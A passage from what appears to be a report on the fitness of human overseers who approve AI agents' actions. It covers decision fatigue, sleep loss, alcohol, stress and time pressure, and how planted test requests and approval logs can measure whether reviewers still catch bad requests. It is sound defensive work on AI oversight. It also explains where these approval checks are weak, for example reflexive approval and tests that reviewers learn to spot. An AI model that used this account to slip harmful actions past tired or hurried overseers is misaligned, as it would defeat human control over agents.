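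Repetition did not always make these participants worse. After three tasks, the researchers showed the participants their results. In the second round, the participants fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28% in the first. They were about as likely as before to check further, but their checks more often exposed the defect, and they more often recognized it. Practice may explain part of the gain, but the participants had also learned which of their own solutions were wrong, which an overseer does not learn by approving 60 harmless requests.

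Each of these mechanisms requires a different record. The count of 60 approvals is most useful for judging habituation, especially if the requests looked alike. How far vigilance has declined depends on the time since the manager's last break, and the problem of rarity depends on how often the manager meets a bad request. A break may restore vigilance, but it would not make dangerous requests more common.

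### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is a common explanation for poor decisions late in a series, but the evidence for it is much more disputed than its popularity suggests. The idea is that making decisions is itself draining, so after many of them people fall back on whatever is easiest. If this is right, 60 approvals would weaken the manager's judgment even if every request were different and interesting.

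The most famous evidence for this check comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, in three sessions separated by food breaks. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that mentally depleted judges accept the status quo, which meant denying the prisoner's request.

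The easy answer for those judges was to deny parole, but for a manager with a queue of prompts it is usually to approve, so the same theory predicts that a tired manager will tend to approve. Citing the parole study to show that tired overseers become too cautious misapplies it.

Critics doubt that fatigue caused the pattern. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, recounts an objection by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, who interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to win parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but they did not report whether it was as steep.

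Glöckner's own objection is that a judge with five minutes left before a meal break will avoid starting a case that looks long. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for unfavorable ones. In Glöckner's simulation, 46% of unfavorable cases would fit into those five minutes but only 12% of favorable ones, so refusals cluster at the end of the session. A simulated judge who never tired and made no errors produced a curve of favorable rulings much like the real one.

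This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues report that judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. When Glöckner simulated rulings without this foresight, the decline appeared only if he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did, and let each ruling correlate slightly with the one before. His simulations show that much of the decline could be an artifact, though fatigue could still have a smaller effect. A commentary in Nautilus dismisses the result altogether, arguing that the effect is too large for any psychological mechanism to produce.

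Research in hospitals and clinics is divided too. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, reviewed 82 studies and found significant effects in 45% of the quantitative tests, far more than chance alone would produce. But they also found inconsistent definitions and measures of decision fatigue, and a researcher who can choose among definitions after seeing the data has many chances to find an effect.

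Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, fixed their analysis before they had access to the data, so they could not choose it to suit the results. They studied a Swedish telephone service in which nurses rate how urgently callers need care. The full data set covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests each used about 2,800 to 9,600 calls.

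The best of these tests used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour. Both groups took calls from the same queue in a practically random order. If fatigue pushes people toward easy answers, the morning nurses should have relied more on their usual rating for each type of complaint and given higher ratings to be safe. The differences were close to zero. A second comparison, of calls before and after breaks, gave the same result. In all four main tests, the data favored no effect by a factor of more than 22.

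The researchers also showed how easily someone could have found the opposite. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15% of calls around 8 in the morning and 21% around midnight, when different people call and other clinics are closed. The increase looks like fatigue if you ignore those differences.

This is strong evidence against a general tendency for judgment to drift over a working day. It is weaker evidence about approvals, because Andersson and colleagues measured shifts in ratings and had no record of dangers that nurses missed. The nurses also spoke to each caller for about seven minutes on average, guided by a decision-support system, so they could not respond by reflex, as an overseer can to a permission prompt.

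A company therefore has no good reason to assume that making 60 decisions has mentally exhausted its manager. But it can reasonably suspect that the manager has stopped reading, and it can check this without settling the dispute.

### Measuring an overseer

Asking the overseer whether they are still paying attention won't help much. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed or failed to fix a hidden defect. Heart and breathing data from a smartwatch did not distinguish successes from failures either. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator, but mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

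*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), distinguishes agents whose every material action a person approves from more independent agents that ask for help only when they need it. It proposes that an institution could claim the first arrangement only if its approval log showed reviewers taking time over requests, sometimes editing them and sometimes rejecting them. If the log showed reflexive acceptance, the agent would count as the more independent kind, regardless of its settings. The draft does not test whether these signs predict how often reviewers catch problems, so each should be interpreted with some care.

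Approval time works best as a minimum threshold. If the ledger request takes 40 seconds to read, an approval after three seconds proves that the manager did not read it. A long delay is only weak evidence that the manager did read it, because they may have been doing something else. In the programming study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code.

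The refusal rate is informative only if the company knows what share of requests are bad, and companies rarely know this. Suppose the manager refused none of 60 requests. If 5% of requests were bad, an overseer who caught every bad one would refuse none of the 60 less than 5% of the time, so the log would be a serious warning. If 0.1% were bad, the same overseer would refuse none about 94% of the time.

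Planted tests avoid this problem. The company puts harmless imitations of bad requests among the real requests and intercepts any that the overseer approves. Because the company knows how many it planted, it can calculate the overseer's catch rate directly. Hsu and colleagues recommend considering such tests, and Anthropic's swapped command was one.

The difficulty is numbers. Suppose an overseer catches a share *p* of *n* planted tests. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that behaves well with small numbers, gives a 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate:

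[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

The table applies it to overseers who all catch one test in five.

| Tests caught | Measured catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |

Ten tests cannot distinguish a manager who catches half of all bad requests from one who catches almost none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, a company would need just over 100 tests early in sessions and the same number late in sessions. At one test per shift, that would take a single manager more than 200 shifts. The company should therefore pool results across its whole team to learn how catch rates change with the number of approvals, even though it will learn much less about any individual.

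The company may still want to know whether this manager is fit to approve requests tonight, and a single hard test is nearly useless for that. Suppose the company thinks the manager is equally likely to be fresh, and catch 17% of hard tests, or worn down, and catch 5%. If the manager misses one, the probability that they are worn down rises only from 50% to 53%, because fresh people miss most hard tests too. The company learns more from an easy test. If a fresh overseer would catch it 90% of the time and a worn-down one 40%, a miss raises the probability from 50% to 86%. Easy tests are therefore better for checking whether somebody is reading at all, though the company still needs realistic ones to estimate how many bad requests get through.

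Planted tests also change what they measure. If a manager sees 60 requests a shift and one in 1,000 is dangerous, adding one test per shift makes bad requests about 18 times as common. That may help by keeping the manager more alert, but the measured catch rate may not hold for shifts without tests. Overseers may also learn to recognize the tests without getting better at spotting real dangers, so the company needs to vary them. It should tell overseers their results immediately, because participants in the programming study improved considerably after seeing theirs.

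### What a better check is worth

Measuring attention costs money, and so does waiting for somebody more attentive. The first section compared these costs with a simple formula that ignored unnecessary refusals. A fuller version includes them:

loss avoided = q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·C

Here *q* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the catch rate, and *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. In the second half, *f* is the rate at which the overseer refuses actions that were fine, and *C* is the loss from each such refusal.

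For the ledger, *q* is 5% and *L* is $10 million. The manager has passed the 50-prompt mark, so suppose that *d* is 5%, the late figure from Anthropic's experiment, and that a rested manager at 06:00 would manage the early figure of 17%. If both refuse good rebuilds equally often, the second half of the formula cancels out, and the improvement is worth:

0.05 × (0.17 − 0.05) × $10 million = $60,000

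Freezing payments until 06:00 costs about $33,000, so waiting comes out about $27,000 ahead.

Those catch rates come from testers approving commands in a practice environment, and the company has no evidence that its managers do as well or as badly with ledgers. A faulty backup may be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. The 17% also comes from people who were early in a session, which is not the same as having slept, and 19 hours awake may widen the gap. If the real gap were half as large, waiting would lose about $3,000.

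False refusals could also change the answer. Suppose refusing a good rebuild costs $100,000 in further delay. Waiting would no longer be worthwhile if the rested manager refused good rebuilds about 28 percentage points more often than the tired one. If the tired manager, who catches only 5% of mistakes, refused more than about 26% of good rebuilds, the company would do better with no check.

The calculation also shows that waiting achieves little by itself. A rested manager who catches 17% of mistakes still misses 83%, which leaves an expected loss of $415,000 per rebuild. Suppose an engineer restored the backup to a test copy and compared it with the live ledger, and this raised the catch rate from 17% to 60%. That would cut the expected loss by $215,000, more than three times the gain from replacing a tired reader with a fresh one.

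At 02:40 the company should check the log before it accepts the manager's approval. If the manager answered the last 20 requests in a couple of seconds each, or has just missed an easy planted test, the company should start the freeze and pass the decision to somebody else. Otherwise, the 60 approvals alone do not disqualify the manager, but the ledger request should not use the same format and button as the previous 60. The company could present it as a plan that shows the backup's age and the option of a freeze beside the deletion, and start the comparison on the test copy while the manager reads.

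## Checking for sleep loss, alcohol and illness

An approval log can show that a manager has stopped reading, but not when they got up, what they drank at dinner or whether they have a fever. Airlines and nuclear plants have rules for checking such things before people start work. The manager in the ledger case got up at 07:40 and had been awake for 19 hours by 02:40.

### What sleep loss impairs

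Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000), in *Development of Measures of Fatigue*, kept 39 people awake for 28 hours and, on another day, gave them measured doses of alcohol, up to a blood alcohol level of about 0.1%. Roughly half were long-haul truck drivers, and the rest had other jobs in road transport or the Australian army. In both conditions, the participants took the same eight tests several times, including a test of logical reasoning and the Mackworth clock, a monotonous task in which a person watches for a rare signal.

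| Average result | 13 hours awake | 18 hours awake | 22 hours awake | 0.05% alcohol | 0.1% alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare signals detected | 12.0 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Correct answers in the reasoning test | 23.6 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 20.1 |
| Self-rated tiredness, out of 100 | 39 | 59 | 75 | 32 | 45 |

Between 13 and 22 hours awake, the number of signals people detected fell by 41%, but their correct answers in the reasoning test fell by only 5%. Alcohol clearly impaired both. In 2010, Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled studies of people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. They also found that sleep loss greatly increased lapses of attention, but its effect on the accuracy of reasoning was small enough to be due to chance.

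A tired overseer may therefore argue well and still miss the dangerous detail. The manager could give sensible reasons for preferring the rebuild to the freeze without noticing that the backup is a month old. The written standard that the company adapted from medicine is weak here because it mostly tests the ability to explain and compare options, which sleep loss may barely affect.

Sleep loss may still impair judgment. Williamson and colleagues note that earlier studies found it harmed performance on the same kind of reasoning test. They suggest that their participants may have kept up because the test was interesting, but most approval prompts are dull. *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults*, a 2023 review, reports larger effects on more mundane tasks. It also reports that tired people fall back on habitual actions, which for this manager means approving.

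Newer work mostly supports the finding about attention. In *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* (2021), people took smartphone tests after a night without sleep, and simple attention declined the most of the cognitive abilities measured. The evidence on a single night of short sleep has been more mixed. In *Does One Night of Short Sleep Matter?*, Wüst, Capdevila and colleagues (2023) pooled studies of such nights and reported evidence of reduced alertness.

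### Hours awake and blood alcohol

Researchers use alcohol as a benchmark for impaired performance because the law already limits drinking before driving. *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997), a well-known comparison, used a test of hand-eye coordination. According to a summary by Williamson and colleagues, it found that about 18 hours awake impaired performance as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the Australian driving limit. In Williamson and colleagues' own tests, 17 to 19 hours awake was equivalent to 0.05%, and 18 to 20 hours to 0.1%.

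A single extra hour awake is unlikely to do as much damage as doubling the alcohol. The averages make it look that way partly because each one covers only the people whose scores fell to the alcohol level during the hours analyzed. For 0.1%, this left out about a quarter of participants on the clock test and more than half on some other tests. The whole group's average on the clock test reached the 0.05% level after about 16 hours, but took about 21 hours to reach the 0.1% level.

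In *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003) compared a blood alcohol level of 0.05% with 24 hours awake. They object that earlier comparisons did not properly allow for people getting better at tests with practice, and measured change with the wrong statistic. Williamson and colleagues gave everyone a half-day practice session to reduce the practice effect, but they could not separate sleep loss from the time of day, because their participants were most short of sleep in the small hours, when the body clock lowers alertness anyway.

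Driving studies suggest that sleep loss also impairs people outside the laboratory. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* describes a study on real roads in which drivers who had been up all night weaved roughly as much as drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. The researchers had to stop many drives early because the drivers were too tired.

A company could reasonably start checking overseers after 16 or 17 hours awake, though "19 hours awake is like being drunk" is too simple. The exact hour matters less than how much the person has slept lately. According to *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase* (2016), long hours awake harm vigilance more as sleep loss accumulates over many nights.

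### Why tired people misjudge themselves

After one very long day, people generally know they are tired. In Williamson and colleagues' study, participants' tiredness ratings nearly doubled between 13 and 22 hours awake. Participants in *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* (2020) also realized they were doing worse, although they reported trying harder.

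Self-assessment is less reliable after many short nights. In an experiment that Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published in 2003, people spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. Test performance kept declining in those with six hours or less, but their ratings of their own sleepiness soon leveled off. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* (2022) reports that the effects of repeated short nights can match those of several days without sleep.

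Two people who report the same sleepiness may also differ in how well they can pay attention. *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency* (2018) compared younger and older adults during three weeks of short sleep at shifting hours. Both groups reported similar sleepiness, but the younger adults had more lapses of attention. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* (2020), participants felt less impaired after drinking coffee, but their driving in a simulator got worse.

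A company should therefore ask overseers for facts they can report accurately. It will learn more from "When did you wake up, and how long did you sleep on each of the last three nights?" than from "Are you all right to continue?"

### Alcohol, medicine and illness

As of August 2026, *Alcohol or drugs* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, bars pilots and other crew members from flying within eight hours of drinking any alcohol, while under its influence, or with a blood alcohol level of 0.04% or more. It also bars them from flying while using any drug that affects their faculties in a way that reduces safety.

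At a company with AI agents, the pilots' eight-hour rule would mostly affect the fallback approver. The manager on shift has presumably been working all evening, but a colleague asleep at home may have had wine with dinner. To take over at 02:40, that colleague must have finished their last drink by 18:40. A company that wants a fallback approver at night therefore has to tell them beforehand that they are on call.

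Someone can still be impaired after their blood alcohol returns to zero. *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use* describes an experiment in which young pilots drank in the evening until their blood alcohol reached 0.10% to 0.12%. More than 14 hours later it was back to zero, but they still flew worse in a simulator than after a placebo. Short sleep also strengthens the effect of a drink. According to *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function*, people who had spent five hours in bed on each of five nights were as sedated by one dose of alcohol as people who had spent eight hours were by twice that dose.

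Illness has no equivalent of the 0.04% alcohol limit. Before a flight, US pilots go through a self-check list called IMSAFE, which stands for illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and emotion. The list has no pass mark, but it prompts pilots to consider causes they might otherwise overlook, such as a cold remedy that makes them drowsy. A company could have overseers go through the same list at the start of each shift. The company doesn't need a diagnosis, only to be told that an overseer isn't well enough to approve a deletion that night.

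Chemical tests are harder to cheat than a checklist, but people still try. According to *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026), US nuclear plants reported that 1,174 workers failed drug or alcohol tests in 2025, the most in five years. Others were caught trying to cheat. The law also limits how far employers may monitor staff.

### How airlines and nuclear plants limit fatigue

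US airlines and nuclear plants both limit hours on duty. The table's airline duty limits come from the eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, which covers crews without relief pilots. The airline rest rules come from *14 CFR 117.25*, as reproduced by the pilots' union ALPA, and the nuclear limits come from the eCFR's *Work hours*.

| Limit | Airline pilots | Nuclear plant staff in safety-related jobs |
|---|---|---|
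| Longest duty | 9 to 14 hours, depending on the starting time and number of flights | 16 hours in any 24 |
| Rest before the next duty | 10 hours, with a chance to sleep for 8 | 10 hours, or 8 for some changes of shift |
| Longer break | 30 hours in any 7 days | 34 hours in any 9 days |

The nuclear rules also cap work at 26 hours in any 48-hour period and at 72 hours in any seven days. Over longer periods, plants must either give staff a minimum number of days off or keep their average to 54 hours a week. The airline limit is shortest for pilots who start between midnight and 04:00, at nine hours.

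None of these limits is based on hours awake. If the manager got up at 07:40 and started work at 18:00, then at 02:40 they would have been awake for 19 hours but on duty for less than nine, which complies with both sets of duty limits. The nuclear rules also let plants exclude from work hours up to about 30 minutes of unscheduled work done from home during a rest break, such as giving advice by telephone. A request that wakes an on-call overseer at night might therefore not count as work.

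Both industries therefore add a judgment about the individual. Airline pilots make it themselves. They must state before each flight that they are fit, and under *14 CFR 117.5*, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, the airline may not let them continue if they report being too tired. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, refused to set a limit on hours awake, even one of 24, in *Clarification of fitness for duty standards under 14 C.F.R. § 117.5*, its reply to a letter of January 2017. It asks whether the pilot can perform their duties "at the highest level of safety". It says no objective scientific standard for measuring fatigue exists, and relies on training to help pilots judge their own condition. It acknowledges that fatigue is most likely, and most severe, between 02:00 and 06:00.

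The FAA has a point about individual differences. But its answer depends on self-knowledge, which is exactly what people lose after many short nights.

The eCFR's *Fatigue assessments* requires nuclear plants to have another person assess a worker who seems drowsy on duty, reports being too tired to work safely, or was involved in certain incidents. The plant must also reassess a worker who returns after a break of less than 10 hours. The assessor usually meets the worker face to face and must consider current fatigue, fatigue built up over time, and the time of day. Someone who reported a colleague as drowsy may not assess that colleague, and the plant may not conclude that a worker is fit merely because their hours were legal.

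That last rule suits AI oversight because it stops a company from using a compliant shift schedule as proof of fitness. The arrangement is also easy to copy. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), assessors need no special training beyond the general course, though a supervisor doing the assessment should be qualified to direct or oversee the worker's job.

The nuclear rules also protect workers who admit to being tired. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* reports that in 2002 the regulator found plants forcing exhausted staff to work and firing some who refused. If a payments company penalizes managers for standing down, all of them will soon report being fit, even when they are not.

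In June 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed loosening these rules. The proposal would allow different hours when events force staff to stay on site, and plants would no longer have to send the NRC annual data on fatigue. The basic limits would remain.

### The psychomotor vigilance test

The best-known direct measure of alertness is the psychomotor vigilance test. A signal appears on a screen at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds, and the person presses a button as soon as they see it. The standard version takes 10 minutes, and a shorter one takes 3. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* (2012) counts a reaction slower than 500 milliseconds as a lapse. Pressing before the signal is a false start. The test requires no special knowledge, and people improve little with practice, so an employer can repeat it often.

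A reaction-time test reliably detects sleep loss in groups, but it is much less reliable for one person on one night. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol* (2022), participants' average reaction time rose from 286 to 316 milliseconds after a night without sleep, but their lapses stayed at just under three, so an employer who counted only lapses would have missed the sleep loss.

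The spread of those reaction times allows a rough estimate of the test's errors. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and a company stands down anyone slower than 314 milliseconds. It would stand down about 16% of rested people but only about half of those who had been up all night. If one overseer in ten had been up all night, roughly three-quarters of the people it stood down would be rested. Comparing each person with their own rested scores should reduce these errors, because some people are naturally slow.

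Measuring reaction time is useful only if slow reactions also predict bad decisions. Williamson and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how losses on their tests relate to the risk of a crash. The link between pressing a button slowly and missing a line in an approval prompt is even less direct. Failing the test is a good reason to hand the decision to somebody else, but passing it is weak evidence that the manager will notice a stale backup.

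### Choosing a check

Sleep loss is hard for a colleague to see. Citek, Elmont and colleagues (2015), in *Sleep Deprivation Does Not Mimic Alcohol Intoxication on Field Sobriety Testing*, gave 29 adults police sobriety tests, once after a full night's rest and once after at least 24 hours awake. The tired participants did not look drunk on the tests. A colleague who expects slurred speech or a stagger will probably not notice that someone is exhausted, particularly over chat.

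| Check | Cost | Accuracy | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A few seconds | Useful after one long day, poor after many short nights | Claim to feel fine |
| Limit on hours awake | A few seconds, plus a replacement | Ignores individual differences and earlier short nights | Give a later waking time |
| Colleague's observation | A few minutes of another person's time | Better for drunkenness or obvious illness than for sleep loss | Make an effort during the call |
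| Reaction test | 3 to 10 minutes, plus earlier rested scores | Good for groups, with many errors for individuals | Respond slowly when setting the rested scores |

The company can accept "I'm too tired" at once, because managers have little reason to pretend to be exhausted unless standing down would let them avoid an unpleasant decision. It should check "I'm fine" against other evidence, starting with the limit on hours awake, which takes almost no effort to apply and doesn't depend on how the manager feels. Call records and login times can sometimes confirm how long the manager has been awake.

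For the ledger decision, the company can estimate whether sleep loss alone justifies the freeze. Interpolating between the results that Williamson and colleagues published gives a drop of about 28% in the signals participants detected after 19 hours awake, compared with the start of the day. By 02:40, when they had been awake for almost 21 hours, the drop was about 39%. The manager got up later than they did but faces the same low point of the body clock, so the manager's figure may lie between the two.

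If sleep loss lowers the chance of catching a bad rebuild by the same proportion as it lowers detection on the clock test, a rested manager would have to catch at least 17% to 24% of bad rebuilds to gain the 7 percentage points needed to justify the freeze. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were only at the bottom of that range, even early in their sessions. If the manager does no better than they did, being rested helps too little to clearly justify the freeze.

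Sleep matters more when the check is better. If comparing the backup with the live ledger raises the rested manager's catch rate to 60%, as in the earlier example, losing 28% to 39% of that would cost the company about $85,000 to $117,000 per request, compared with $33,000 for the freeze. This would not apply if the comparison showed the mismatch so plainly that even an exhausted reader could not miss it.

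No experiment has shown that detection of bad rebuilds falls along with detection on the clock test, so these figures are only a guide, but they support a rule. After 16 hours awake, an overseer can still refuse requests, start the freeze and approve actions that anyone can reverse. An irreversible deletion needs approval from someone who has slept and has answered the same questions about sleep, drink and illness. At 02:40, the manager is three hours past that limit. The company should start the freeze and skip the reaction test, because the test would take up to a third of the 30 minutes the agent allows, and the manager still couldn't approve the deletion after passing it.

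## Judging the effects of stress and short time

Handing the ledger decision to a rested colleague does not extend the agent's deadline. If that colleague answers the phone at 02:45, only 25 of the 30 minutes remain to decide on an irreversible deletion. Stress and shortage of time usually occur together in an emergency, but a company should assess them separately because either can occur without the other.

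### What acute stress does to thinking

Acute stress is the body's immediate response to a threat or challenge. According to *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025), heart rate and sweating rise within seconds and settle within minutes of the threat's end, but the hormone cortisol stays high for 40 to 60 minutes. A manager who dealt with an outage at 02:00 may look calm at 02:40 while their cortisol is still high.

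Researchers have standard ways of producing this response. In the cold pressor test, people hold a hand in water at 4°C or colder. The Trier Social Stress Test usually has a stronger effect. *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026) describes a version in which participants had five minutes to prepare a pitch for their dream job. They then gave the speech without their notes to two unsmiling "experts" in lab coats, who filmed them. Finally, they did difficult arithmetic aloud and started again after every mistake.

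Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled 51 stress experiments with 2,486 participants. Stress lowered scores for working memory (holding facts in mind while using them) by 0.20 standard deviations and for cognitive flexibility (switching to a new rule or way of thinking) by 0.30. If scores follow a bell curve, the average stressed person would do worse than about 58% of unstressed people on working memory and 62% on flexibility. The flexibility figure comes from only six studies with 280 people, and the true effect could be close to zero.

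Working memory suffered mainly when people had a lot to remember. The effect was 0.30 standard deviations under a heavy load and a negligible 0.05 otherwise. A company can therefore reduce the harm by keeping the age of the backup, the missing payments and the option of a freeze on the screen, so the manager doesn't have to remember them.

Stress also made people worse at ignoring distractions but better at holding back a habitual response, which might help a manager who habitually clicks "approve". Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that the analysis had put many of the tasks in the wrong categories. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the categories followed earlier research. The improvement in holding back habitual responses was only just statistically significant, so a company should not rely on it.

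The evidence that stress makes people reckless is weaker than commonly believed. In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 data sets with 1,829 participants and found that stress made choices slightly riskier and more reward-seeking, by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect appeared after psychological stressors such as public speaking but not clearly after physical ones. That may be why *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016), which used cold water as the stressor, found no effect in 120 people.

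Stress doesn't reliably make people impatient either. In *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) pooled 11 studies in which people chose between a small sum soon and a larger one later. They found no consistent effect, though their margin of error leaves room for a moderate one. An earlier review had linked stress to a preference for the sooner reward, but it included questionnaires about hardship in people's lives, which don't measure brief stress.

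One experiment found that stress improved decision-making. Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, put 61 students through a group version of the Trier test, while 58 others read an article aloud and did sums with nobody judging them. Everyone then took a test of decision-making competence, which measures skills such as resisting the framing of a question and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. The stressed group averaged 106 on a scale where the unstressed group had an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The true gain could be anything from almost nothing to about 11 points. Scores also varied more in the stressed group, so stress may have helped some people and harmed others.

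Those students took the competence test after the frightening part was over, whereas a manager facing the ledger request is still in the middle of it. Laboratory stress is also mild, and most participants in such experiments are students. But stress can affect professionals too. Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues reported in 2012 that paramedics made more errors in a high-stress simulated emergency.

A company should not disqualify an overseer merely for being stressed. The average effects of stress are small and vary in direction, and a racing pulse does not show whether a particular person gets worse under stress. Panic matters when it stops someone from weighing the options, as it did for Miss MB in the operating theater. The company can check for this by asking the overseer what the options are.

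### What a time limit does

Stress seems to do more harm when time is short. Doroc and colleagues gave 42 people, mostly students, puzzles with objectively right answers. Each puzzle showed eight items with weights and values, and participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Everyone did 72 puzzles after the Trier test and 72 on a different day after a harmless version of it.

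Doroc reports that stress made no difference when participants had time to spare. They ran out of time on about a third of the puzzles, and on those, stress lowered accuracy by an average of five percentage points. On the ones that had a solution, accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, not much better than guessing. Participants under stress answered "no" more often, so they presumably did better on the puzzles that had no solution. Some eye-tracking evidence suggests that they looked at more items but for less time each.

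The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they are now trying to repeat it. Their paper also links higher cortisol to worse decisions overall, so stress may do some harm even without a deadline. If the result holds up, it still won't show that a hurried manager will refuse the agent's request. In the puzzle, people answered "no" when they couldn't find a combination that worked. When a manager is searching a request for faults, giving up too early leads to approval instead.

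Time pressure has no consistent effect on people's willingness to take risks. Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, gave 38 students one, two or three seconds to bet a small or a larger sum. The less time they had, the more often they chose the larger bet. Each bet was as likely to win as to lose, so choosing the larger one was not a mistake. Some earlier experiments found instead that hurried people became more cautious.

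The effect on how people use information matters more for approvals. According to the research Lin and Jia review, people under moderate time limits may work the same way but faster, while people under severe limits use fewer of the available clues and hold less in mind. A deadline is therefore most dangerous when it makes the overseer skip a step.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under the time limit, but still slightly less than they gave their own first estimate.

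In about 7% of the assessments made with AI, an expert who had been right without AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong estimate. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI still improved the experts' accuracy overall and offset some of the harm from hurrying. Relying on a good adviser when time is short can be sensible, but an overseer can't justify relying on the agent's proposal in this way, because that proposal is what they are supposed to check.

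Other experiments do not show the same pattern. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for emergency clinicians, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to switch from their first decision to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer were better at keeping their own answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its good advice. Higher stakes made participants take longer but did not make them better at resisting wrong advice. They followed it more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

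Giving an overseer ten more minutes to think about a prompt may achieve little. The extra time is more likely to help if the overseer can use it to find something out, such as when the backup was made.

### Consent under pressure in hospitals

Doctors sometimes need a patient's consent within minutes. Patients in the HERO-2 trial, which compared two anticoagulant treatments, had to decide whether to join while they were having a heart attack. Williams, French and White reported in 2003 that only 18% of the patients in their study of consent to the trial read the information sheet before agreeing or refusing. Staff could explain the trial aloud, so the others may still have been informed, but a signature was no evidence that a patient had read the sheet. Similarly, an approval logged two minutes before a deadline is no evidence that the overseer read the information about the proposed AI action.

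In a newer study, *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026) examined distress without extreme time pressure. They interviewed 56 patients at two German university hospitals after the patients had given consent and before treatment began, and scored three of the four abilities that make up decision-making capacity.

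| Ability | Average score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.3 | 6 |
| Appreciation | 3.5 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 4.8 | 8 |

The interview has no pass mark, so the low figures do not show that these patients were unable to consent. About half of the patients who completed a distress questionnaire had clinically relevant anxiety. More anxious patients felt more torn about their decision, but the researchers found no significant link between anxiety and capacity scores. With only 48 completed questionnaires, they could easily have missed a weak link. The questionnaire also covered the past week, which is a poor guide to how someone feels when signing.

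These patients' gaps in knowledge resemble the ones to look for in an overseer. Many did not know whether their cancer was curable or how urgently they needed treatment. Hardly any mentioned the option of treating only the symptoms. A manager who can describe the rebuild accurately but cannot explain the 30-minute limit and does not mention the freeze has the same two gaps, and calming the manager down would not fill them.

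### When experts can decide quickly

Fire commanders often have seconds to decide, and many decide well, so a company might reasonably ask why an experienced manager should need an hour of checks. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. They recognized the kind of fire they were facing, thought of a suitable response, and imagined what would happen if they used it before acting.

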